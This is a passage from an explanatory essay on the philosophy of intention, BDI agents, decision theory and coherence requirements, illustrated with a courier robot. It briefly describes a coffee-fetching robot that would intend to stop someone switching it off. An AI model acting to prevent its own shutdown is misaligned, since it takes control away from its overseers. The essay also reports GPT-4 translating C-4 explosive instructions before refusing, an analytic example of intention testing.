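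The best-known argument for transitive preferences is that an agent without them can lose everything through trades it is willing to make. Suppose the courier has parcel A and 10 units of charge. It prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and it would give up 1 unit of charge each time to swap its parcel for one it prefers.

1. A dispatcher offers B in exchange for A and 1 unit of charge. The courier accepts, and has B and 9 units.
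2. The dispatcher offers C in exchange for B and 1 unit. The courier accepts, and has C and 8 units.
3. The dispatcher offers A in exchange for C and 1 unit. The courier accepts, and has A and 7 units.

The courier is back where it started, but with 3 fewer units. If its preferences stay the same, a second round leaves it with 4 units, too few to deliver A, which takes 6.

The argument assumes that the courier considers each trade separately. A courier that foresaw the whole sequence might refuse the first offer, and philosophers have since revised the argument to deal with such cases.

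Even if the pump works, being exploitable seems to be only a symptom of the problem. Suppose the courier keeps the same preferences but works in a depot where no dispatcher tries to exploit it, so it loses no charge through bad trades. If the losses were what made its preferences irrational, those preferences should now be fine. But if they are still irrational, something was wrong with them before anyone offered a trade, and the pump doesn't explain what it was, even though it revealed the problem.

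A more direct explanation of what might be wrong is that the courier's preferences cannot guide it to a choice among the three parcels, because whichever one it picks, it would rather have had another. This is true even if nobody exploits the courier. But it counts against the preferences only if an agent's preferences ought to be able to guide such a choice, and a defender of the car example might deny that they always can.

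### From a decision tree to intentions

An agent that has chosen an act by expected utility may still not have formed an intention to do it. It might recalculate a moment later and choose something else. In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (1991), Rao and Georgeff showed how the result of the calculation can become an intention in a BDI agent.

The analysis starts from a decision tree, a diagram with decision nodes where the agent chooses, chance nodes where events outside the agent's control determine what happens, and terminal nodes with payoffs. In the example, Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives, can stand for the House again, which he is sure to win, stand for the Senate, which he might lose, or retire. Before choosing, he can commission an opinion poll on whether he should switch. Winning a Senate seat is worth 300 to him, keeping his House seat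 200, and losing the Senate race 100.

The construction removes chance from the tree:

1. Find a chance node, such as the result of the poll.
2. Make one copy of the tree for each result, with the chance node cut out and the branch leading straight to what follows that result.
3. Repeat with each copy until no chance nodes are left.

Phil ends up with four trees, one for each combination of a yes or no in the poll and a win or loss in the Senate race. Each tree is a possible world, and its remaining branches are all his choices. The probability of each world is the product of the probabilities on the chance branches followed to produce it.

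Phil's belief worlds are the four worlds with their probabilities and all their branches. His goal worlds are the same trees without the branches in which he retires, which he does not consider worth pursuing, and with a payoff on each remaining path. Deliberation then prunes these trees to the paths it selects as best, which make up his intention worlds. Phil therefore believes he could retire but does not have it as a goal, and he may have standing for the Senate as a goal without intending it.

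Which paths remain depends on the decision rule. Maximin, a cautious rule, picks the act whose worst result is best. Standing for the Senate could leave Phil with 100 and standing for the House guarantees 200, so by maximin he unconditionally intends to stand for the House, with or without a poll. By expected utility, standing for the Senate is better if his chance of winning, w, is above 0.5, since 300w + 100(1 − w) equals 200 when w is 0.5. His chance is above 0.5 after a yes in the poll and below it after a no. He therefore intends to take the poll and has conditional intentions to stand for the Senate if the answer is yes and for the House if it is no.

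The courier may be in a world where the charger is free or one where it is occupied. Its best path is to recharge in the first and to leave with A at once in the second. Because it doesn't know which world it is in, it can't simply keep the best path in each. It has to compare whole courses of action across both worlds, weighted by probability, before pruning. If it could ask about the charger before joining the queue, it could respond to each world separately. Asking would then have an expected utility of 18p + 10(1 − p), or 11.6 when p is 0.2, compared with 10 for either act without asking. The poll is useful to Phil for the same reason.

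After pruning, the agent can store "recharge first" as an intention and check it against its other intentions without consulting the probabilities again. In *BDI Agents*, a shorter account of the construction, Rao and Georgeff go on to drop the numbers and treat propositions as simply believed or not, desired or not, and intended or not. That suits designers who have no good estimates of probabilities and payoffs, but an agent with only yes-or-no beliefs could not find the courier's turning point at 0.2.

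### Finding plans inside a policy

Conversely, one can look for intentions in an agent built to maximise expected utility. Many such agents use a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of the possible states of the world, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. Solving the MDP produces a policy, which assigns an action to every state.

*On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (Simari and Parsons, 2006) shows how to translate policies into plans and back. To get a plan from a policy, the method starts in the current state and repeatedly follows the action the policy assigns, assuming the most likely result each time, until the value of the states stops rising. The last state is the intention, and the actions leading to it are the plan. To get a policy from a plan, the method gives the states along the planned path steadily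 increasing values, such as 1, 2 and 3. A standard algorithm then spreads these values to neighbouring states, so that an agent that strays from the path can find its way back.

They also proved that a BDI agent's plans match an optimal policy if both its deliberation and its means-end reasoning maximise expected utility, provided that it breaks ties in the same way as the agent following that policy. This condition is demanding because a typical BDI agent decides what to achieve before it works out how. To choose the best intention, it would need to know how costly each one is and how likely it is to succeed, which it usually finds out only by planning.

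In *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, Simari and Parsons call the translations theoretical, since an agent with an optimal policy can just follow it. Their experiments comparing MDP and BDI agents are more useful for choosing a design. In Tileworld, a simulated grid where agents score by reaching holes before they disappear, the MDP agent did consistently better in small worlds but not in large ones, where the MDP could not be solved exactly.

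An intention recovered in this way is the state the policy leads to, but nothing in the policy makes the agent stick to it. If one action goes wrong, the policy may lead to a different state, and by this method the agent's "intention" has changed without any reconsideration. Such an intention lacks the resistance to reconsideration that, for Bratman, was most of the point of having intentions.

### Intention as the reason for a choice

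*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in terms of the agent's reasons for choosing an action. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action also guaranteed the outcome.

For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the insurance money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car. The definition separates what an agent aims at from side effects it only foresees.

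The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π′:

E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U, with the outcomes in Y fixed as they would be under π]

E stands for expected utility and Y for a set of outcomes. If the inequality holds, getting the outcomes in Y was enough to make π worth choosing over π′. Y must also be minimal, meaning that the inequality fails if any outcome is removed from Y. The definition allows an agent to have several reasons at once. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, and none of these would have been enough alone. She then intends all three. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but removing that outcome from the set makes no difference, so she does not intend it. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which each outcome is fixed, so that an agent does not intend outcomes that would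 have happened by luck whatever it did.

Suppose p is 0.5 and the courier recharges first, which is worth 13. If B were going to be delivered anyway, leaving at once with A would be worth 18, and the courier would do that instead of recharging, so it intends to deliver B. Suppose recharging also keeps another robot waiting. If that robot were going to wait anyway, leaving at once would still be worth only 10, and the courier would still recharge, so it does not intend to make the robot wait.

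An agent also intends the means to its goal. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee intends to get the beans and operate the espresso machine. If it first has to stop someone from switching the robot off, it intends that too. These steps count as intended because the robot could skip any of them if the result were guaranteed.

So far the definition relies on the agent's own probabilities and utilities, which an observer often cannot see. Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version that tests whether the agent changes its policy when an outcome in the environment is fixed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses optimally under every such change to the environment and departs from its alternative policy only for a strictly higher utility.

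Researchers have applied this test to the video game CoinRun. An agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level keeps running to the end even when they put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in varied places stops going to the end once it has the coin, so it did intend to get the coin.

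They also tried GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. When they instructed it to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a yellow fruit, and it stopped when the user mentioned bananas unprompted. If the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. The result was less clear in a third case, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But it may not have noticed what the text was about until the user named C-4, or naming it may have made GPT-4 weigh harmlessness more heavily. These demonstrations used a handful of prompts, and changing a prompt can easily change more than one outcome. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) replaces the test's yes-or-no answer with a measure called an intention quotient, meant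 for judging responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm.

The definition covers the intention *with which* an agent acts, which Ward and colleagues distinguish from an intention for the future. Someone who intends to write a book review next month but has not yet opened the book has not yet taken any action to explain. So we can use their definition to determine what the courier is recharging for, but not whether it will keep to its plan if a better option appears.

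### Where the options come from and how long the choice takes

The formula ranks only the options on a list, and the courier's list came from the search for means in the previous section. If another robot would have been willing to take parcel B, the best option was missing from the list, and more accurate probabilities would not have added it. Rao and Georgeff note that an agent may not be able to list all of its alternatives, and that its existing intentions shape the list. Phil may be choosing between the House and the Senate only because he already intends to be rich and famous. If he already intended to stand for the Senate, the House would not be an option.

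According to Pollock, people choose a plan by weighing its expected value against the expected values of its rivals. This is less demanding than finding the best of all possible plans, because they compare only the plans they have thought of. He adds that a plan includes its timetable, since an excellent plan can lose all its value within hours.

Calculation also takes time. With ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties, Rao and Georgeff's construction would give the courier 1,024 worlds to compare. If A's deadline passes during the comparison, delivering A is no longer worth 10, and the courier's result is based on an outdated value.

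*BDI Agents*, by Rao and Georgeff, describes the same difficulty in air traffic control, where their system was then on trial at Sydney airport. The wind can change while the system is working out the best landing sequence, and again while the aircraft are following that sequence. A faster but less accurate calculation reduces the first risk. Decision theory deals with the second by requiring the system to recalculate whenever something changes, but this takes time and exposes it to further changes. An ordinary computer program would carry out its original choice to the end, whatever changed. As a compromise, Rao and Georgeff have the system store its latest choice as an intention and reconsider it only after a significant change. An agent that treats its existing plans as settled also has fewer options to compare.

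## What consistency between beliefs, goals and intentions requires

Suppose the courier robot learns that the charger will be occupied all day. It has enough charge to deliver parcel A or parcel B, but not both. If it still intends both deliveries, it is structurally irrational, although it could sensibly intend either one alone.

### Five combinations to avoid

Philosophers usually state consistency requirements as combinations of attitudes that a rational agent doesn't have. Four of the five below are in Kiesewetter and Worsnip's inventory of structural irrationality, and the other, intention-belief consistency, comes from Bratman.

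| Requirement | Forbidden combination | How the courier could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Means-end coherence | Intending an end, believing that one will achieve it only if one intends a certain means, and not intending that means | It intends to deliver both parcels, believes it will manage this only if it intends to recharge, and does not intend to recharge |
| No contradictory intentions | Intending to do something and intending not to do it | It intends to deliver A today and intends not to deliver A today |
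| No intending the impossible | Intending to do something that one believes one cannot do | It intends a trip of 16 units and believes that its battery holds at most 15 |
| Intention-belief consistency | Having intentions that could not all succeed if one's beliefs were true | It intends to deliver A, intends to deliver B, and believes that it has 10 units and cannot get more |
| No akrasia | Believing that one ought to do something and not intending to do it | It concludes that it ought to recharge first and forms no intention to do so |

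Contradictory intentions could not both succeed whatever the agent believed, and an intention that the agent believes impossible could not succeed if that belief were true. So an agent that satisfies intention-belief consistency also satisfies the two rows above it. Means-end coherence and the ban on akrasia are different because they find fault with an agent for an intention it lacks. (Whether it must then form that intention, or may give up the end or the belief instead, is a question about the form of the requirements.)

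Some philosophers have tried to explain all structural irrationality as having attitudes that cannot all succeed. A belief succeeds if it is true, and an intention succeeds if the agent does what she intended. Kiesewetter and Worsnip doubt that this explains akrasia. The courier's belief that it ought to recharge can be true while the courier drives off without recharging.

None of the five requirements applies to ordinary desires, so the courier can still want both deliveries. It is less clear which ones apply to goals. Rao and Georgeff require an agent's goals to be consistent with one another and the agent to believe them achievable, which roughly applies the middle three rows to goals. Means-end coherence would be an odd requirement for goals, since an agent often adopts a goal in order to start looking for the means.

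### Which means an agent has to intend

Means-end coherence requires an agent who intends an end to intend whatever she believes is necessary for it and won't happen unless she intends it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the case of a dentist who intends to remove a tooth and believes that she cannot do it without causing pain. She has to intend to use her instruments, since she won't use them otherwise, but she doesn't have to intend the pain, because she will cause it whether she intends to or not. Similarly, the courier cannot deliver A without draining 6 units from its battery, but it need not intend to drain them.

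The exception can even cover a drastic action. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, repeats a case that John Broome adapted from Frances Kamm. A doctor intends to relieve a patient's pain, and believes that the morphine this takes will kill the patient as a side effect. She also intends to admit someone new to her full hospital, and believes that she can free a bed only by killing a patient. Killing a patient is now a necessary means to something she intends. Yet she need not intend to kill anyone, because she believes that she will do it anyway in treating the pain. (She may be open to other criticism.)

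Skill creates exceptions too. Bratman describes a basketball player who intends to shoot a jump shot and knows that he will have to stop on his left foot. A practised player intends only the shot and leaves the footwork to habit, but a beginner who has to think about his feet probably also needs to intend to stop on his left foot.

The requirement also depends on timing. A new doctoral student intends to earn her degree and knows that she will one day have to intend to submit the final paperwork. She can wait to form that intention if she trusts herself to do so when the time comes. Given these exceptions, opportunities to be means-end incoherent may be very rare, according to the encyclopedia. The courier does have such an opportunity on a day when the charger is free, because it cannot return to the depot between deliveries. If it intends both deliveries, it has to intend to recharge before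 it leaves.

### How two good intentions make a bad pair

Bratman separates two strengths of consistency. An agent's intentions are weakly consistent if they could all go into one plan that is internally consistent. They are strongly consistent, relative to the agent's beliefs, if they could all go into one plan that is consistent with those beliefs. We can put this in terms of possible situations. Let *I* be the set of things the agent intends and *B* the set of things it believes:

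- Weak consistency: in some possible situation, everything in *I* comes true.
- Strong consistency: in some possible situation, everything in *I* and everything in *B* is true.

The courier's two deliveries are weakly consistent, because a robot with more charge could make both, but not strongly consistent, because the courier cannot make both with only 10 units and no way to recharge. The table uses strong consistency. Bratman argues for it on the grounds that we form intentions about the future largely to coordinate what we do, and a plan that coordinates well has to fit the world we believe we are in. He adds "other things equal", which allows exceptions.

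To get from two acceptable intentions to one unacceptable pair, we have to put them together. Philosophers call the principle that does this agglomeration. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, state it as a rule of logic: if an agent intends φ and intends ψ, then it intends φ and ψ together. For the courier, the reasoning goes like this:

1. It intends to deliver A.
2. It intends to deliver B.
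3. So, by agglomeration, it intends to deliver both A and B.
4. It believes that it cannot deliver both.
5. So it intends something that it believes it cannot do.

If we only ever looked at one intention at a time, each would pass and we would never find the fault.

An agent also has to check each new intention against all its existing intentions together, because intentions can be compatible in pairs but not as a set. Suppose the courier had three parcels that each took 4 units of charge to deliver. It would have enough charge for any two, which would take 8 units, but not for all three, which would take 12. If its program compared each new delivery with each earlier one separately, the courier would accept all three and run out of charge on the last.

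### Intending without expecting to succeed

The courier believed outright that it would fail, but more often an agent is just unsure. Bratman intends to stop at a bookstore on his way home, but he knows that once he gets on his bike he goes into "automatic pilot" and may forget. If he thought about it, he would believe neither that he will stop nor that he won't. Still, he plans to stop, and that doesn't seem irrational.

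Other things equal, it is irrational to intend to do something while believing that one will not do it, but it need not be irrational to intend it without believing that one will. Bratman called this difference the asymmetry thesis.

The thesis makes sense if intentions are for coordination. Bratman can prepare for a stop that he might forget by leaving a little early, bringing his wallet and tying a bag to the handlebars as a reminder. But if he believes that he will ride straight home whatever he does, preparing for the stop is pointless, and he should consider another way to get the book.

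Gilbert Harman held a stronger view, that intending to do something involves believing one will do it. If he is right, Bratman doesn't intend to stop at the bookstore. In *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of a collection of Bratman's essays, Millgram illustrates Harman's point with a joke about a man who doesn't worry about retirement because he plans to win the lottery. But the asymmetry thesis can also explain the joke, since anyone who understands lotteries believes he will lose. A remark that Paul Grice discussed is better evidence for Harman. It sounds odd to say "I intend to go to the concert, but I may not go", even though the speaker admits only to being unsure. Bratman thought there was another way to explain the oddness, but he didn't attempt it in his 1984 paper.

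Donald Davidson describes a man typing through layers of carbon paper who is trying hard to make ten copies at once but doubts that he will succeed. If he does succeed, by skill and in the way he was trying to, he makes ten copies intentionally without believing that he is doing so. This refutes Harman only if we add the premise that people intend whatever they do intentionally, which would mean that the man also *intended* to make ten copies. Harman rejects that premise, so he can say that the man intended something more modest, such as to try. Bratman rejects it too, so the bookstore is a better example for him, because the forgetful cyclist has a plan before he does anything.

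Harman's view is attractive because it explains why means-end incoherence is a mistake. On this view, someone who intends an end believes she will achieve it. If she also believes she can achieve it only by some means, and that she won't take that means, her beliefs contradict each other. Brunero's *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency* attributes to R. Jay Wallace the view that this irrationality just consists in having inconsistent beliefs. But as Kiesewetter and Worsnip point out, someone who doesn't intend a means may still expect to take it unintentionally, and then her beliefs are consistent. People can also be wrong about what they intend. Millgram reports Bratman's reply that such a person can have consistent beliefs and an incoherent plan, and that we still don't call her rational.

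### Two targets and one prize

Harman and Bratman both reject the Simple View, the premise that to do something intentionally, one must intend to do it. Bratman argues against it using three versions of a video game.

In the first case, he guides a missile towards a target. The game is hard and he doubts that he will succeed, but he hits the target through skill. He hits it intentionally, so the Simple View implies that he intended to hit it. This is not a problem for the view, because a person can consistently intend to do something while doubting that they will succeed.

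In the second, he plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He again hits target 1 intentionally, so on the Simple View he intended to hit it. He was trying just as hard to hit target 2, so he must have intended to hit that too. These two intentions are still consistent, since he might have hit both targets.

In the third version, the two machines are linked so that they shut down if he is about to hit both targets at once. He gets a reward for hitting either target, and he knows he cannot hit both. He plays both games anyway, because the better chance of hitting one target outweighs the risk of a shutdown. Suppose, for example, that he has an independent 30% chance with each hand, and the machines shut down whenever both shots would have hit. If he plays one game, he wins 30% of the time. If he plays both, he wins when exactly one shot would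 hit, which is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42% of the time.

Suppose he hits target 1. The argument then runs:

1. He hit target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, he therefore intended to hit target 1.
3. His attitude to target 2 was just the same, so he intended to hit target 2 as well.
4. He knew that he could not hit both, so these intentions were not strongly consistent and he was irrational.
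5. But playing both games was sensible, and he need not have been irrational at all.

Bratman concludes that the Simple View is false. The player aims at each target without intending to hit either one in particular. He might instead intend to try to hit each, or to hit one of the two.

Aiming at target 1 and intending to hit it would move his hand in the same way, but they differ in what they require of the rest of his planning. If he intended to hit target 1, he would have to rule out anything he believed incompatible with hitting it, such as hitting target 2. He does not rule out hitting target 2, and he keeps shooting at it with his other hand.

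The player has chosen to pursue each target, so in the ordinary sense he has two goals that he knows are incompatible. A designer who follows Rao and Georgeff could not give an agent both goals, but she could give it the single goal of hitting either target and let it shoot at both as a means to that goal.

### Whether the player intends to hit both

In Bratman's game, the player steers one missile by watching target 1 and the other by watching target 2, and he stops because he sees that he has hit target 1. It would be strange to say, as a defender of the Simple View could, that he intentionally hit only *one of the targets* and not target 1 in particular. That would be right if he had fired one gun at a pair of targets too close together for him to aim at separately.

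Another defence is that the player does intend both hits, but the reward justifies an inconsistency that would normally be irrational. Bratman replies that the reward gives the player a reason to *try* for each target, which he can do without intending to hit each.

Sverdlik argues in *Consistency Among Intentions and the 'Simple View'* (1996) that Bratman's argument fails to disprove the Simple View, although he thinks there are other reasons to believe it false. He also suggests that a special sort of example casts doubt on a commonly accepted principle about forming intentions, which Bratman uses. In a note, he observes that Bratman elsewhere calls the consistency requirement defeasible in "special circumstances" without specifying them. The linked games look rather special, and if they are an exception, the player can rationally intend to hit both targets and the fourth step of Bratman's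 argument fails. Bratman's reply about trying would help him here only if one can try to hit a target without intending to hit it.

Núñez reports that some philosophers think one can't. Others say that a settled goal just is an intention, or accept the Simple View. Anyone persuaded by one of these arguments will probably conclude that the player rationally intends two things he knows he cannot both achieve. Núñez doesn't take sides, but he offers them a weaker requirement, which he calls End-Intention Consistency. Under this requirement, an agent who intends one end must not also intend a second if she believes that *intending* the second would prevent the first.

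The player passes this test because he is not a good enough shot to believe that intending to hit target 1 would stop him from hitting target 2. If target 1 were so easy that he was sure to hit it once he intended to, he would fail the test, because that intention would prevent him from hitting target 2. The courier also fails, because whichever parcel it takes first, it believes that its intention to deliver that parcel will use up charge it needs for the other. So the designer's choice between the two requirements makes little difference for an agent that can count on doing what it intends.

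### Objections to agglomeration

Anyone who thinks the player rationally intends to hit each target also has to restrict agglomeration. If he intends to hit target 1 and intends to hit target 2, the unrestricted rule implies that he intends to hit both, which he knows is impossible.

Khaitovich and Özgün mention another complaint, that agglomeration pushes agents towards "one enormous compound intention". Someone who intends to buy milk, call her father and retire at sixty would have to intend all three as one package. This is an implausible picture of how people think, and it might make it harder for them to satisfy their desires. Khaitovich and Özgün keep the principle for their logic but admit it is contentious.

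Bratman's 1984 argument relies on a weaker principle than their rule. He says only that if someone rationally intends A and rationally intends B, it would not be irrational for her to intend A and B together, but she never has to form that combined intention. Even under this weaker principle, the courier cannot be rational in intending each delivery, because it would be irrational to intend both together.

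Even the weaker version has trouble with long lists. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe the preface paradox, in which an author believes every claim in her book but says in the preface that some of them are surely wrong. Her beliefs are inconsistent, though many people would find them sensible. Intentions can raise a similar problem. Suppose a driver has thirty deliveries to make, each with an independent 95% chance of success. Her chance of completing all thirty is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If she intends each delivery and believes that at least one will fail, her intentions cannot all succeed while her beliefs are true. Calling her irrational seems harsh, because she has to intend each delivery to plan her route, and her doubt about the whole list gives her no reason to drop any particular parcel. Perhaps Bratman's "other things equal" should cover cases like this.

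### When belief comes in degrees

The driver's problem gets harder if she has only probabilities and no outright beliefs. A probability of 0.21 can't be true or false, so we need another way to define when intentions fit with beliefs.

We could forbid only sets of intentions whose joint success has probability zero. This is very lenient. If the courier thought it had a 1% chance of reaching the charger, it could intend both deliveries and promise both customers their parcels.

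We could instead require the agent to think each intended action more likely than not. Bratman considers this a weaker form of the view that intending involves believing, and he objects that it stops intentions from combining. Suppose the courier has an independent 70% chance of making each of two deliveries. Each delivery meets the requirement, but the chance of making both is 49%, so the intention to make both does not. Applying the threshold to the whole set of intentions would avoid this mismatch, but it would make the driver with thirty parcels irrational again.

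The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a related problem for means-end coherence. Someone believes that he can arrive on time only by stealing his neighbour's car, which he refuses to do, but he also thinks there is a very small chance of making it by bike. One could say that he may still intend to arrive on time, because he isn't certain that he needs the car. The encyclopedia suggests that perhaps he may only have arriving on time as a goal, not intend it, which would let him pedal hard without telling anyone to expect him.

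Richard Holton proposed in 2008 that intentions can be partial, as beliefs can. Roughly, an intention is partial when the agent also has alternative intentions that serve the same end. The player could partially intend to hit target 1 and partially intend to hit target 2, both to get the reward. Holton holds partial intentions to a weaker standard of consistency. They may exclude one another, as long as there is no particular one that the agent believes will fail.

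Holton's account fits the linked games well and explains why the player can't plan his evening around hitting target 1. Bratman would say that the player intends only to try for each target. The two accounts agree about what he may do and what he may count on, so much of their disagreement is about how broadly to use the word "intention". Holton's account is less useful for the driver's case, because the thirty deliveries are not alternatives.

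### Leaving room in a plan

A partial plan is a plan with gaps, which is different from a partial intention. The gaps can keep it from conflicting with other plans. Bratman and colleagues give the example of someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch and also plans to buy a book. Her plans are inconsistent if she intends to pay for the book in cash, but they can be consistent if she has not decided how to pay, because she can use a credit card.

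This suggests that a partial plan is consistent with the agent's other intentions as long as at least one way of filling it in is compatible with them, even if the agent has not yet chosen it. If the shopper believes that she has left her cards at home, no way of filling in the plan works, and she has to change her plan for lunch or for the book.

A gap in a plan can also hide a conflict for a while. Suppose she has two errands after lunch and hasn't decided how to pay for either. The card would cover either one but not both. Each errand is consistent with lunch when checked separately, so she has to check all three plans together to find the conflict.

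Bratman and colleagues also require an agent to fill in its plans over time, at least as far as it believes necessary to carry them out. By the time a shopper reaches the till, she has to intend some way of paying.

The courier can use a gap in the same way. If it intends to deliver both A and B itself, it has a conflict as soon as it learns that it cannot recharge. If it intends to deliver A and get B delivered somehow, it has no conflict as long as it believes that another robot might take B, but it has to find that robot before B's customer stops waiting.

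## What form the requirements take and why an agent should meet them

Jo, the would-be killer from the first section, intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes this requires using a cleaver, but he does not intend to use one. Almost everyone agrees that his attitudes clash, but philosophers disagree about how he must resolve the clash and whether he has any reason to.

### Narrow and wide scope

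Let I(X) mean that an agent intends X, and let R(…) mean that rationality requires whatever is in the brackets. B is the agent's belief that she will achieve an end E only if she intends a means M. There are then two ways to write means-end coherence:

- Narrow scope: if I(E) and B, then R(I(M)).
- Wide scope: R(if I(E) and B, then I(M)).

The two versions differ only in the position of the R, but this changes what Jo must do. He has the end and the belief, so on the narrow-scope version he must intend to use a cleaver. On the wide-scope version he only has to avoid having the end and the belief without intending the means. He can do that by intending to use a cleaver, deciding not to kill Jay, or giving up his belief about cleavers.

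A traffic law works like the wide-scope version. Suppose the law requires that if you drive, you carry a licence. If you are driving without one, it does not follow that the law requires you to carry a licence, because you could also comply by parking. To conclude from the wide-scope version that Jo must intend to use a cleaver, we would need the further principle that if p is true, and rationality requires that if p then q, then rationality requires q. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that philosophers widely reject this principle.

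### Bootstrapping

If people always have a reason to do what rationality requires, then on the narrow-scope version Jo has a reason to intend to use a cleaver, and he gave himself this reason just by deciding to kill someone. Philosophers call this "bootstrapping", and most find it unacceptable. Beliefs raise the same problem. John Broome points out that every proposition entails itself, so if believing something made it reasonable to believe whatever follows from it, every belief would make itself reasonable.

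Defenders of narrow scope can reject the added premise instead. Niko Kolodny, for example, denies that we always have a reason to do what rationality requires. On that view Jo is irrational if he doesn't intend to use a cleaver, but this gives him no reason to use one.

Wide scope avoids the problem more directly, though perhaps not completely. *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (Raz 2005) holds roughly that if we have a reason to do something, we also have a reason to do whatever would help us do it. On this principle, if Jo has a reason to be coherent, he has some reason to intend to use the cleaver after all, since that would make him coherent. But the principle has odd results elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hungry man who could end his hunger by eating a sandwich or by killing himself. It sounds wrong to say that his hunger gives him any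 reason to kill himself. Defenders reply that it does, and that we find this odd only because people don't mention reasons that others vastly outweigh.

Restricting the principle to necessary means does not remove the problem. If Jo is psychologically unable to give up his end or his belief, he can become coherent only by intending to use the cleaver. Michael Bratman replies that the reason to be coherent doesn't apply when an agent cannot change the attitudes in question.

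### Symmetry

Critics object to wide scope because it treats all ways of removing a clash alike, and they think some are worse than others. The woman who judges that she ought to get back to her conference paper, but does not intend to, can satisfy a wide-scope ban on akrasia by giving up that judgment. But if she gives it up only because she does not intend to act on it, she looks worse than someone who starts work because she believes she should.

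Broome and others reply that a separate rule prohibits forming or dropping one attitude on the basis of another in this way. The wide-scope requirement identifies the bad combination of attitudes, and the separate rule excludes bad ways of resolving it. Kolodny thinks the requirement itself should make this distinction. The reply seems good enough for means-end coherence in particular, where the objection is weaker. Someone who intends to run a marathon and finds she is unwilling to train can sensibly give up the marathon for that reason. She would be at fault only if she stopped believing that marathons require training.

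### The toxin puzzle

Perhaps an agent should be coherent because coherent intentions are useful. This argument assumes that the benefits of having an intention can be reasons to form it, which Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983 puts in doubt.

A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do you no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. The money would be in your account by morning, and you could then decide not to drink. But you may not hire a hypnotist, or make a side bet that would give you another reason to drink.

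By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. You know this tonight, so you can foresee having a good reason not to drink it and no reason to drink it. Kavka concluded that you cannot form the intention to drink just because having it would earn you the money. On his view, intentions depend on reasons for the intended action.

David Gauthier disagreed, arguing that it can be rational to form the intention and carry it out if doing both would leave you better off than never forming it. You would be ill for a day and a million dollars richer. This is true of the whole plan, but when you pick up the glass you can keep the money without getting ill, and it is hard to see what reason you still have to drink.

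Ordinary intentions also have benefits before they are carried out. Because Bratman intends to fly home on Sunday, his wife can arrange to meet him. But he also expects to have good reasons to fly when Sunday comes, so he never has to form the intention for those early benefits alone.

The puzzle is a problem for anyone who wants to justify coherence by its benefits. If Jo intended to use a cleaver, his attitudes would fit together. Like the billionaire's million, that is a benefit of having the intention, and it doesn't count in favour of using a cleaver. Kolodny raises the same difficulty about coherence in general. We normally believe something because the evidence supports it, and intend to do something because it seems worth doing. It seems to be the wrong kind of reason for having an attitude that it would fit with our other attitudes.

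### Whether there is any reason to be coherent

In "Why Be Rational?" (2005), Kolodny asked what reason anyone has to meet these requirements. It isn't enough to show that a general tendency to be coherent is useful. A habit of checking the stove before bed may be useful, but it gives you no reason to check on a night when you haven't cooked. The general tendency might not even be very useful, because people can become coherent by dropping an attitude they should have kept.

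Some philosophers answer that we don't need an independent reason to meet the requirements, just as we don't need a selfish reason to be moral. They hold that the clash between two attitudes is itself a reason not to have both. Critics find this much less obvious than the claim that we have a reason not to be cruel. Kolodny has described concern for coherence for its own sake as a concern for "psychic tidiness".

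He also tries to explain why we seem to have a reason to be coherent. On his account, when we tell someone that she is being irrational, we point out what she already believes she has reason to do. So the requirement seems to her to have the force of a reason, even if her belief is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that doesn't fit this account. A woman intends to kill her boss and believes that she can do it only by poisoning the office coffee, which she does not intend to do. She knows that she ought to give up the murder, but instead she forms the intention to poison the coffee. This removes the conflict between her end and her means, even though it goes against her own judgement about her reasons.

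Raz agrees that adopting an end does not create a reason to take the means. Reasons for the means come from whatever makes the end worthwhile, whether or not the agent has adopted it. In his example, Annabel cares only about her career and not about feeding her two-year-old, but she still has a reason to buy food for the child. Jo has no reason to take a cleaver with him, because killing Jay isn't worthwhile.

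Raz compares a teacher who believes he ought to care how well he teaches, but doesn't, with one who does care but fails to write the detailed comments he believes good teaching requires. Both are weak-willed, and Raz thinks the second teacher's failure to take the means to his end involves no special "instrumental" kind of irrationality. He treats such incoherence as a sign that an agent is not functioning well, as blurred vision is a sign of poor eyesight. Functioning well is good in general, but it doesn't follow that one has a reason to do so on every occasion. On this view, as Wallace (2005) summarises it in *Comment on Raz*, taking the necessary means is one of several virtues of agency that help us achieve what we set out to do.

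This explains why we can criticise Jo without wishing he were more coherent. But when we notice that our own intentions clash, we feel we have to change something, and a mere sign of poor functioning doesn't seem to explain that feeling.

In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan observes that Raz's objections turned out to apply to coherence requirements in general. Sylvan also doubts that steps like laying the blocks of a toy house are means to building it, since they are parts of that action. Even if these steps are not means, an intention to build the house can clash with a refusal to lay any blocks, so the question about coherence remains.

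### Deriving the requirements from belief

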